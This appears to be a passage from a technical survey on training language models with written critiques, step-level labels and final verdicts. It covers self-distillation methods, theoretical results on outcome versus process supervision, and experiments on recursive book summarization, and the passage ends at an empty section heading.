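Newer methods don't need a separate repair model. The model answers a request and receives written feedback, and the same model with the feedback in view then acts as a teacher for the model without it. In the self-distillation method of Song and colleagues, which trains the model to give its revised answer straight away, each revision counts in proportion to this weight:

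weight of revision = reward of revision − average reward of first attempts

Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, and all eight are correct after revision. The average reward of the first attempts is 0.25, so each revision gets a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely. The usual approach would compare each revision's reward with the average reward of the revisions, so every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the corrections.

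Their other method, critique prediction, adds a second loss. If x is the request, y the first attempt and c the critique, it is

loss = −log P(c | x, y)

Every word of the critique contributes to this loss, so even a failed attempt gives the model a detailed signal.

The table shows how well an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did on its first attempt, without any critique. "Rewards only" is GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same request. The next column gives results when the model saw critiques and revised its answers during training, but learned only from ordinary rewards.

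| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Critiques shown, rewards only | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
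| LitBench (stories, scored 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Showing critiques during training made little difference on most tasks. The model learned to revise well, but not to do better on its first attempt. Turning the critiques into training targets brought large gains on the puzzles and small ones in mathematics.

Qwen3-235B, a model almost 30 times the size of the one in training, wrote all of this feedback. Some of the gain may therefore come from transferring knowledge from a strong model to a weak one. A human critic might transfer knowledge in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show how many hours that would take.

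### Rereading the same answer with feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback without asking for a revised answer. Their method, SDPO, has the model process its original answer again, this time with the feedback in view, and checks how the probability of each token changes. The signal for a token at position t is

signal = log(P(token | request, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token | request, earlier tokens))

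In one of their examples, a user asks for a program that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes "range(1, n + 1)", which in Python includes n, and the user replies "Don't include n." With this feedback in its context, the model gives the "+ 1" a much lower probability. If that probability fell from 90% to 10%, the signal would be about −2.2, compared with close to zero for most other tokens. The model identifies which tokens the feedback applies to even though the feedback doesn't mention a line of code.

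The full objective compares all the tokens that the model could have written at each position, not just the one it chose:

loss = Σ_t KL(probabilities without feedback ‖ probabilities with feedback)

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training reduces it by moving the model's probabilities without feedback toward the probabilities with feedback, which are held fixed.

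For programming problems, the feedback was error messages, failed tests and, where available, a correct program that the model had written in another attempt. On 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO and 48.8% after training with SDPO. It solved 42.7% after training to imitate successful answers written with feedback in view, which is close to the approach of Chen and colleagues.

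Hübotter and colleagues also separated the effect of the feedback's content from that of applying it to particular tokens. A version that averaged the token signals into a single number for the whole answer still beat GRPO, so richer feedback helps even when it only produces a better overall score. Separate signals for each token did even better, which suggests that both the content and the location contributed.

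Accuracy also depended on the source of the feedback. In a shorter run, it reached 39.9% with error messages and failed tests alone, 42.6% with earlier correct programs alone, and 48.3% with both. An earlier correct program is another complete output, not a critique, so the model has to work out for itself where its failed attempt went wrong.

Feedback was especially useful when every attempt failed. On nine problems that the model almost never solved, SDPO found a correct program within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without learning. A pass-or-fail reward would have provided no training signal before the first success.

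These methods depend on the model's ability to interpret feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Scheurer and colleagues had found that only their largest models could follow critiques reliably. Training can also become unstable because the teacher changes along with the model it teaches. SDPO's best accuracy was 50.6% when the researchers kept the teacher close to the original model and 36.1% when they didn't. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* shows that objectives of this kind don't guarantee steady improvement, even if the model earns higher rewards with feedback than without it.

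### Critiques compared with bare verdicts

Two groups tested whether the text of a critique adds anything beyond a verdict. Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked much less well on both the logic puzzle and mathematics.

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a more detailed comparison with a method called Critique-GRPO. The model first samples several answers to a question. If all of them are wrong, it receives critiques and writes revisions. Training then uses the first attempts and selected revisions. It rewards correct answers and gives extra weight to the parts of a revision the model would have been unlikely to write by itself.

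Before using the method, the researchers tested a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it still failed 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. The table shows how many of these questions it solved after each kind of feedback. The last two columns show the average score on eight tests for two models trained with Critique-GRPO. In those columns, the first row shows the best reward-only method instead.

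| Feedback on a wrong answer | Failed questions repaired | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rewards only) | Not applicable | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| "Incorrect" and the right final answer | 6.9% | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4% | 47.1 | 68.3 |

The model repaired no more questions when told the right answer than when told only that its answer was wrong. It repaired more when the critique explained the reasoning. But detailed critiques had a much smaller advantage after training than in the repair test. For Qwen2.5-7B, training with bare verdicts produced almost half of the gain that critiques produced over rewards alone. Most of the remaining gap came from two small tests, on which the critique-trained model solved three more of 40 problems and two more of 30.

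The weighting of revisions also mattered a lot. Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 44.0 when trained with step-by-step critiques but without the extra weight for unlikely passages. Critiques may therefore have helped mainly by leading the model to correct solutions it would otherwise rarely have found.

GPT-4o wrote the critiques for the Qwen2.5-7B result in the table, so the question about learning from a stronger model applies here too. However, Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 when it critiqued its own answers during training, almost the same as the 68.3 in the table. At least for this model, detailed critiques didn't have to come from a stronger one.

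### Whether a critique has to name the place

None of these comparisons uses two critiques that differ only in whether they identify the faulty passage. A step-by-step critique usually both locates an error and explains it. Still, several of the successful examples used feedback that was specific without being localized. "Don't include n" and the instruction to disregard negative numbers both describe what the program should do. A failed test gives an input for which the whole program produced the wrong result. In short outputs, the model can often find the relevant passage itself.

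This seems to be harder in long runs, where a model may take hundreds of actions. *HinT-SD* (2026) reports that feedback given at a fixed or badly chosen point often misses the actions that contributed to the failure. Giving feedback after every action is inefficient because many actions were fine. The method therefore selects where to give feedback.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, took a similar approach when training its Composer 2.5 model. It inserted a short hint at the point where the model could have acted better, then trained the model to behave without the hint as it did with it. Cursor used this for localized problems, such as a bad tool call or a confusing explanation, where there is a clear place to put the hint.

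A critique without a fixed location could be an advantage for an interaction flaw. Suppose a reviewer writes that the hospital plan takes 60 hours but the staff have only 48. Marking step 10 would single out one task arbitrarily. SDPO could instead make "5 hours" slightly less likely in all twelve steps, and cutting every task to 4 hours would bring the total to 48. If the reviewer writes that the plan has no way back to the old system, there is no passage to penalize. But SDPO also compares tokens that the model didn't write, so it could make a thirteenth step more likely where the plan ended.

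This would work only if the model could trace the critique to the right parts of the plan. Otherwise, it might shorten tasks that really need 5 hours, or add a step for restoring the old database without assigning anyone to decide when to use it. The reviewer would also have to notice the flaw, and a critic trained on bugs planted one at a time gets little practice at that.

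## What the theory says about local labels and final verdicts

The experiments on step labels and critiques usually changed more than one thing at a time. A mathematical model can hold the learner and the task fixed and vary only whether the learner sees a label for every step or one verdict at the end. Theorists have proved that the difference can be modest or enormous, depending on what they assume about how steps combine into a result and how much of the task the learner's past attempts have covered.

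### Counting the information

Suppose a model writes 30-step solutions that are right half the time, and the first error in a wrong solution is equally likely to be at any step. A verdict of right or wrong then carries 1 bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Half of the solutions also contain an error to locate, and singling out one of 30 equally likely steps is worth log₂ 30, or about 4.91 bits. Together that makes

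1 + ½ × log₂ 30 ≈ 3.45 bits

The proportions depend on how often the model succeeds.

| Solutions that are right | Verdict | Added by the place of the first error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 4.91 bits | 4.91 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 4.42 bits | 4.89 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 2.45 bits | 3.45 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.49 bits | 0.96 bits |

A pass-or-fail label therefore carries at most the one bit that Song and colleagues attribute to it, and only when passes and failures are equally common. When the model always fails, the verdict carries no information, but the location of the error carries almost 5 bits.

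Bits measure how hard a label is to predict, not how much a model can learn from it. A reviewer who passes or fails solutions by flipping a coin also supplies 1 bit per solution. Even an accurate label may not help much. If a reviewer marks step 2 of the hospital plan as wrong, the model still has to find which of many possible rewrites would fix the backup. A better measure of usefulness is how many attempts a learner needs before it does well.

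### When a total is enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies a learner that has a fixed collection of past attempts, each H steps long. Each step earns a reward that depends on the current state (the situation so far) and the action taken. The data include every step's reward under process supervision, but only the sum of the rewards under outcome supervision.

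The learner can estimate the step rewards from the sums, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from the totals on many receipts. It picks the set of step rewards that best matches the recorded totals, then proceeds as if a reviewer had supplied them. Theorem 1 limits how far these estimates can mislead it about the average total that a new model would earn. With probability at least 1 − δ,

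error ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts and N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. Quadrupling the attempts halves the error. Going from 10 steps to 40 multiplies the bound by 8, so the same guarantee requires 64 times as many attempts. The required number of attempts grows polynomially with the number of steps, which is far slower than doubling with every added step.

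C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new model takes an action in a given state and how often the recorded attempts did. Suppose past hospital plans chose at random between two versions of each of the 12 steps, and a better model always chooses the first version. If the state doesn't record earlier choices, the better model makes each choice twice as often as the past plans did, so C is 2. Its complete plan, however, appeared only once in every 4,096 past plans. Jia and colleagues proved that the ratio for single choices is enough, although the obvious analysis uses the ratio for complete plans.

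This is surprising because errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel. An estimate might be 1 point too high for one step and 1 point too low for the next, and every total would still be right. But different attempts reach the same state by different routes. If the errors before that state varied by route, no fixed error afterwards could cancel them all, and some totals would be wrong. Errors that are the same on every route can remain, but they don't change which complete attempt the learner rates higher.

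Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in H. They suggest that any gap seen in practice comes from the training algorithms.

Language models do not fit the assumptions well. If the state is all the text so far, two attempts that have diverged never return to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes essentially the ratio for complete attempts, which can grow exponentially with length. A model may treat differently worded texts with the same content alike, which would restore some of the overlap, but the theorem does not account for this.

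The polynomial factor also increases the number of attempts needed. Ren and Xie (2026) proved in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that, with good coverage, a learner that sees only noisy totals needs a number of attempts that grows as H⁴/ε², where H is the number of steps and ε is the shortfall it can tolerate. The known minimum with step rewards grows as H³/ε². For 30 steps, totals may therefore require about 30 times as many attempts, ignoring constants. But each attempt with step rewards needs 30 labels, so the total number of labels could be about the same.

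Both papers extend their results to preferences between whole attempts. In Jia and colleagues' bound, preferences add a factor of V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 1,200 when V is 3. When one plan is far better than another, reviewers choose it almost every time, so it is hard to tell from their choices how large the gap is.

Under the same theory, Jia and colleagues prove that using step labels from sampled continuations directly as rewards, such as the soft labels in *Math-Shepherd*, can lead to a worse model. Suppose one step lowers the chance of a right answer from 80% to 60%, while another raises it from 10% to 40%. The harmful step gets the higher soft label, 0.6 against 0.4. Rewarding the change in the chance of success, here −0.2 and +0.3, avoids this problem if the estimates are accurate, whichever model wrote the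 continuations.

### Where verdicts fall exponentially behind

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses its own attempts. When coverage is good, a learner that sees only the total reward for each attempt needs at most about H times as many attempts as one that sees a reward for each step, where H is the number of steps. But the paper also describes a two-step task in which total rewards are almost useless.

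The learner picks one direction from a very large set, hoping to hit a hidden target. Let c be how closely its choice points to the target, from −1 for the opposite direction to 1 for an exact hit. Unless it hits the target, its average rewards are

first step: (1 + c) / 3

second step: (1 − c) / 3

The two step rewards always add up to 2/3, plus 1/9 for an exact hit. A learner that sees both rewards can work its way toward the target, because the second reward shows how close each attempt came. That information cancels out in the total, which shows only whether the attempt hit the target. If the directions have d dimensions, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards and exponentially in d with totals. The total is still a sum of step rewards here, but the learner lacks coverage, because no practical collection of attempts includes every direction.

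A learner can also create a coverage problem for itself. Suppose the second step of a plan offers a choice between A and B.

| | First step | Second step with A | Second step with B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Mistaken estimate | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A learner that adopts the mistaken estimate chooses B, gets the predicted total of 0.39, and never tries A. Chen and colleagues show that fitting a reward model first and then using it to choose attempts can keep failing this way indefinitely. Their algorithm does the two steps jointly and favours optimistic estimates. Ordinary RLHF also trains the reward model first, but a language model that samples its outputs at random would usually still try A occasionally.

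In many plans, a single failed step can ruin the result. Ren and Xie studied tasks in which the outcome is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They proved that even with good coverage, a learner given only outcomes may need on the order of 2^H attempts, where H is the number of steps. By their bound, a learner facing a 30-step task may need over 268 million attempts to be sure of coming reasonably close to the best result.

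Suppose a plan has 30 steps, each with one right option and one wrong one. About one in a billion random attempts succeeds, so learning that an attempt failed gives the learner almost no information. If a reviewer labelled every step of one attempt, the learner could keep the right choices, switch the wrong ones and succeed on the next try.

However, models in training seldom start from random choices. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 30 steps correctly in 55% of attempts, so each verdict carries almost a full bit of information. Ren and Xie measure this with a coefficient that depends on both the task and the attempts in the data. The coefficient is large when different patterns of step rewards lead to nearly the same outcomes. If two candidate explanations differ on a single step, a verdict can distinguish them only when all the other steps succeed, which happens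 often with a capable model and almost never with a random one.

### Signals that fade with distance

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) asked how well final verdicts can show whether an early step was good. His model covers factory lines as well as AI reasoning, and assumes that every later step makes the effect of earlier ones harder to detect. For example, if each step has a 5% chance of spoiling a sound partial solution and a 5% chance of repairing a faulty one, the result depends less on how the process began the longer it continues.

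Emadi measures how different the outcomes are after a good and a bad version of step t. If at most a fraction η of that difference survives each later step, then

difference at the end ≤ η^(H − t) × difference at step t

In the example, η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)², or 0.81, and after 20 more steps at most 1.5% of the difference remains. The number of verdicts needed to judge a step therefore grows exponentially with its distance from the end. With n verdicts and an initial difference of D, the furthest step a learner can hope to judge lies about

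ln(n × D) / ln(1/η)

steps before the end. For a million verdicts and an initial difference of 0.1, this is about 110 steps if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of verdicts adds fewer than seven steps in the first case and two in the second.

Emadi explains that this doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, because in his setting the coverage ratio grows exponentially with length.

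| How the steps produce the result | Coverage by past attempts | Cost of seeing only the result |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards add up | Good | About H times as many attempts |
| Step rewards add up | Poor, with too many options to try | Exponential in the number of dimensions |
| Every step must succeed | Good | Up to about 2^H attempts |
| The final state decides, and each step blurs the past | Poor, and worse for longer tasks | Exponential in the distance from the step to the end |

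The fading signal may matter less than the formula suggests. If good and bad versions of a step lead to nearly the same outcomes, that step barely affects how often the current model succeeds. Misjudging the step then does little harm, at least until the model improves enough for a good start to make success more likely. Such mistakes matter more to a developer who wants sound reasoning for its own sake, like Uesato and colleagues, who counted wrong steps in solutions with right answers.

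Sampling many continuations from the same point helps only up to a limit if their results are correlated. Emadi calculates that 500 continuations with a correlation of 0.2 are worth no more than five independent ones. But the limit doesn't apply when a model samples continuations independently from one fixed partial solution, because their results are uncorrelated given that solution.

Even if every step has a label, a trainer can combine the labels badly. In Emadi's example, a process has 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. On average, 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% adds less than one correct step on average, but it raises the chance that all 100 are correct to 90%.

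Training directly for a fully correct result is difficult early on. At 95% accuracy per step, the learning signal is 0.6% as strong as when training for the number of correct steps, because improving one step rarely makes the whole attempt correct. Emadi therefore proposes starting with the number of correct steps and gradually giving more weight to complete success.

### Spacing the checkpoints

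A check after step 20 lets a learner judge step 10 without waiting for the result at step 100. Emadi shows that if every step obscures the effects of earlier steps equally, evenly spaced checks are best for the step that is hardest to judge. With m evenly spaced checks among H steps, the longest stretch without a check is H/(m + 1), rounded up. If verdicts are informative for only 32 steps, a 100-step process needs at least three checks, for example after steps 25, 50 and 75.

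When some steps lose more information about earlier steps than others do, Emadi's rule is to place each check as late as the signal allows, then restart the count of lost information from there. This puts checks closer together where information is lost fastest. A developer using this rule needs to know the rate of loss at each step, which is probably easier to measure on a production line with recorded quality grades than in a model's reasoning.

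Each check in this theory assesses the state the process has reached, so it is closer to a verdict on everything so far than to a label on one step. For the hospital plan, two evenly spaced checks would come after steps 4 and 8. At the second, a reviewer could catch the conflict with the frozen database, as long as they counted the freeze as part of the state. But the plan would have used only 40 of the 48 hours by then, and the reviewer couldn't fault it for lacking a way back with four steps still to come. Emadi acknowledges that validity sometimes depends on the whole sequence, as when workers can test a component only after assembly. Such cases still need a final inspection.

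### What written feedback adds

A critique can rule out many wrong ideas at once. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) models a learner that makes an attempt, reads feedback on it and tries again, without seeing a reward. The learner considers many hypotheses about what a good answer looks like and discards those that the feedback contradicts.

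The "transfer eluder dimension" measures the difficulty of a task. It is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which the learner is unsure how well each next attempt would do, because two hypotheses that fit all the earlier feedback still disagree about its reward. If the dimension is small, feedback on a few attempts is enough for the learner to know what it needs to about all the others.

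Their main example is a hidden solution of L steps, each with S possible versions, only one of which is right. The last column applies their formulas, which leave out constant factors, to 12 steps with ten versions each.

| Feedback on each attempt | Dimension grows as | 12 steps, ten versions each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole attempt is right | S^L | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 120 |
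| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 12 |
| The complete solution | Constant | 1 |

A learner that knows where the first error is can keep everything before it and work out the plan one step at a time, trying at most ten versions of each step. If it is also given the correction, it doesn't have to try alternatives. Location added only a few bits per attempt in the earlier count, but here those bits make an otherwise impossible search short.

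Xu and colleagues also prove that if feedback distinguishes every pair of hypotheses that differ in reward, its transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the corresponding measure for learning from rewards. Their guarantees require that the learner can recognize which hypotheses the feedback contradicts, and that the feedback doesn't count against the true hypothesis on average. They apply to a model that learns from feedback in its context, without changes to its parameters. The dimension can be infinite even for an easy task, such as one where the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the other actions' rewards, so it isn't a lower bound on how hard a task is to learn.

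The assumption about feedback fits the hospital contradiction poorly. A reviewer who calls step 8 wrong gives the learner a reason to discard every plan that keeps step 8, including the good one that resolves the contradiction by moving the freeze in step 3. If the reviewer instead says that the two steps conflict, the learner can still consider changing either one.

### Two choices that have to match

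Jia and colleagues' result assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. Suppose the hospital's export can write dates with either the day or the month first, and a later step that loads the records is written for one of the two orders. The plan succeeds, scoring 1, only if both steps use the same order.

| | Import expects day first | Import expects month first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
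| Export writes day first | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Export writes month first | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

If past plans made both choices at random, every option succeeded half the time, so a score for a single choice can't favour either option, however many plans the learner has seen. No other set of scores would work either, because the four scores (two for the export options and two for the import options) would have to add up to 2 for the two matching plans to total 1 each, but to 0 for the two mismatched plans to total 0 each.

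Replacing the sum with the lowest step score doesn't help. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a step reward model from final answers on the principle that a chain of reasoning is as strong as its weakest link. In the date example, both matching plans must score well, so each of the four options needs a high score. The mismatched plans use the same options, so their lowest step scores are also high.

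*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves a general version of this result for an agent that must take different actions in two states. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, and it makes both acceptable behaviours optimal, it also makes the unacceptable ones optimal. But *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that a richer description of the state can resolve the counterexample. If the state at the import step includes the order the export used, scoring a match 1 and a mismatch 0 makes only matching choices optimal. The total is still a sum of step rewards, but one of them now depends on both choices.

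The richer state makes coverage harder. If the state includes one earlier two-way choice, the data has to cover only four combinations of that choice and the current one. If any of 12 such choices might depend on any of the others, the state has to include them all, and the data has to cover 4,096 combinations. A developer can therefore satisfy the assumption about sums by basing each score on more of the plan, but may then violate the assumption about coverage.

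Most interaction flaws affect the average success rates of the individual choices involved. Suppose half of the hospital plans freeze the database early, on Friday, and the rest freeze it later. Independently, half let the emergency department keep using the database, and only the combination of an early freeze and continued use fails. Plans with an early freeze then succeed half the time, while plans with a late freeze always succeed. A score for the freeze alone would push the model towards a late freeze, even in plans where the department has switched to paper forms and an early freeze does no harm.

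Separate scores can also make a learner too cautious. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a game in which one player chooses between a safe option that always gives a reward of 7 and a risky one whose reward depends on both players' next moves. The risky option gives 8 if both make the right move, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. With moves sampled at random, the best-fitting sum of separate scores is only 6.5 when both moves are right, so a learner relying on that estimate would choose the safe option. Similarly, a planner might reject an ambitious design whose parts work well only together.

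Training on verdicts on the whole plan can still teach a model to make two choices that match. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses the reverse case, a game in which two agents succeed only by choosing different actions. It proves that combining separate value estimates can't represent the payoffs, but that policy gradient methods, which make successful actions more likely, do converge. In the date example, suppose a model writes 60% of its exports with the day first. Day-first imports then succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, so training favours day-first imports. That makes day-first exports succeed more often, and the model settles on one convention.

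Verdicts can also train a judge to look for the mismatch. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a model trained only to give the right verdict has to reason about the steps if it can't guess the verdict from superficial features, its verdicts are accurate, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. The last condition fails if reviewers check the export and the import separately, because both steps then count as correct whether or not the dates match. To predict the verdict, the judge would have to compare the two date formats, which it couldn't learn to do from those step labels.

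## Training on parts of a book summary

Many details in a novel matter only because of other details hundreds of pages away. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, using feedback from people who hadn't read them. (A different Wu led the experiment on marked spans in long answers.) GPT-3 is out of date, but the experiment is still a useful test of local feedback because people judged only parts of the task during training, then judged whole summaries at the end.

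### A tree of summaries

GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at once, while the books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 chunks of around 600 tokens, and the model summarized each chunk in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarize again, which gave about 20 summaries per book. Further rounds combined up to eight summaries at a time until one remained. Only the first round used the book's own text. In every round, the model also received as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, as context for the story so far.

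Labellers worked on one node of this tree at a time, either writing a summary of the node's input or choosing the better of two summaries the model had written. This choice is a whole-output judgment on the node's task but local feedback on the book task, because labellers compared each summary only with the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, this text consisted of the model's own earlier summaries.

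Suppose a manager reviews the hospital plan from one-line summaries of its steps. If the summaries include durations, the manager can still notice that the tasks add up to 60 hours. But if the summary of step 3 is only "export the records", the manager can't know that this step also freezes the database.

Rewards didn't pass between nodes either. Each label applied to a single summary, so Wu and colleagues trained the model on each node separately. If a final summary was poor because a chunk summary had left out a crucial clue, only the final summary received the low reward. The researchers would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower summaries as an aid. They chose a simpler method because GPT-3's context was short and the method they preferred would have required more software and made the labellers' job harder.

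### The cost of a whole-book label

A labeller took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary, which together is over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. In the time it took to collect 100,000 labels on nodes, labellers could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

At the lowest level, a labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a chunk, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two. Because labellers compared three summaries of each chunk with one another, a comparison took only 1.8 minutes including reading. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better. An hour spent comparing therefore improved the model more than an hour spent writing, at least for chunk summaries and the smaller of the two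 GPT-3 models.

The factor of 50 applies only to the first label on a book, because someone who has read the book can judge several summaries without rereading it. However, judgments about one book are less varied than judgments about many. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided most of the reading by hiring people who had already read a recent novel for pleasure. These readers took about 11 hours to check five summaries of a book claim by claim and comment on each summary as a whole.

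### Ratings from people who had read the books

Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads for the final evaluation. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better.

The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were much better on average. The whole-book ratings were significantly lower than those for any of the individual tasks in the tree, so the ratings of the parts overstated the quality of the whole.

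Training on more of the tree didn't close this gap. One version of the model learned only from the "first subtree", which is the first 10 to 13 chunks of each book (roughly the first 6,000 to 8,000 tokens) and the summary that combines them. It did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

The researchers suggest possible reasons including too little tuning and a poor choice of which nodes to train on. Labellers also agreed less often when the input summaries were incoherent, so feedback was noisier higher in the tree. A bug or chance could also have contributed. This comparison doesn't test whole-book feedback, because even labellers at the top of the tree judged the final summary only against the summaries just below it.

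Wu and colleagues also had labellers highlight inaccurate, incoherent and poorly chosen passages. Training the reward models on these highlights first didn't improve them, though the researchers describe the attempt as very exploratory.

### How errors passed up the tree

One explanation for the low whole-book ratings is that errors compound. A mistake in a chunk summary becomes part of the input at the next level, and node labels can encourage the model to pass it on. If a lower summary wrongly reports an engagement, a labeller who sees only that summary has to count the engagement as accurate. The labeller may then prefer a higher-level summary that includes the engagement to one that leaves it out, because it seems to have better coverage.

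The other explanation is missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a character for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the chunk doesn't, and the model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Mystery novels have a similar problem, because the importance of an early detail may become clear only near the end.

Some themes are too faint in each chapter to appear in its summary. A novel might build up love or resentment through dozens of small moments. A labeller could approve every chapter summary, yet the final summary would miss one of the book's main subjects. Similarly, the hospital plan overruns even though no single task is too long.

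Labellers most often complained that the model confused characters and their relationships. They also found that it picked out unimportant details and missed the essence of a story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

### What the model reads and what the labeller reads

In this experiment, the model wrote each summary from a small part of the book, the labeller judged it against the same small part, and no reward reached the other nodes. Wu and colleagues didn't vary these restrictions separately, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from local feedback. Any one remedy would help with some of the flaws they describe more than others.

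| Flaw | If the model could read the whole book | If labellers judged against the whole book |
|---|---|---|
| A request to dance becomes a marriage proposal | The model could understand the request | The model could learn to express doubt, but still couldn't know the answer |
| A false engagement passes from one level to the next | The model could check the original scene | Labellers would stop rewarding the repetition |
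| A faint theme disappears | The model could notice the theme | The model could learn to keep small clues, if rewards also reached the chunk summaries |

Models can now read a whole novel at once, so the middle column is no longer hypothetical. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of larger chunks on Claude 2, without training it on book summaries. Each summary's score was the share of its sentences in which GPT-4 found no coherence error. With a tree of summaries, Claude 2 scored 91.1% with 2,048-token chunks and 90.3% with 88,000-token chunks. When it updated a single running summary after each chunk, larger chunks raised the score from 78.6% to 90.9%, probably because it had far fewer updates to make. But a coherent summary can still omit a lot. With the larger chunks, Claude 2 left out the whole first generation of a family saga and concentrated on the ending.

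Kim and colleagues found the same weakness in Claude 3 Opus, which could read most of their novels in one go. Readers judged 91% of its claims faithful to the book, but complained of omissions in 52% of its summaries. At least a fifth of the summaries put too much emphasis on the ending. Readers also found omissions in 81% of the summaries by GPT-4-Turbo, which was given chunks of 100,000 tokens. Both models made fewer mistakes about the order of events than the models given 2,048-token chunks. Newer models may do better, but reading the whole book evidently wasn't enough for these models to choose the right material. Neither study trained a model on whole-book judgments, so it is unclear how much those would have helped.

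### Judging a summary clause by clause

The readers' comments in *FABLES* also show that a summary can contain only true claims and still leave out the central event, an omission that checking each claim separately would miss. When Kim and colleagues asked for evidence, some readers said that for claims about style and intent "an accurate citation would be the whole book." GPT-4-Turbo also identified false claims better when given the whole book than when given the passages that readers had chosen as evidence (F1 of 0.39 against 0.26).

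For faithfulness, though, local judgments are more consistent. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of evaluating 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. One group of annotators rated how faithful each summary was as a whole. Another judged whether each clause was faithful, and the researchers averaged the answers. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators was 14.0 for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause judgments. Part of the difference arises because averaging many yes-or-no answers evens out individual mistakes. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

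Annotators can also save work by judging a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as scores from all the clauses did (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. This probably saves less than half the time, because most annotators said they still had to read the entire source. The first five clauses took a median of 116 seconds each to judge, compared with 41 seconds over all clauses. Krishna and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to coherence or to the choice of what to include, where interaction flaws would appear.

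### Marking coherence errors

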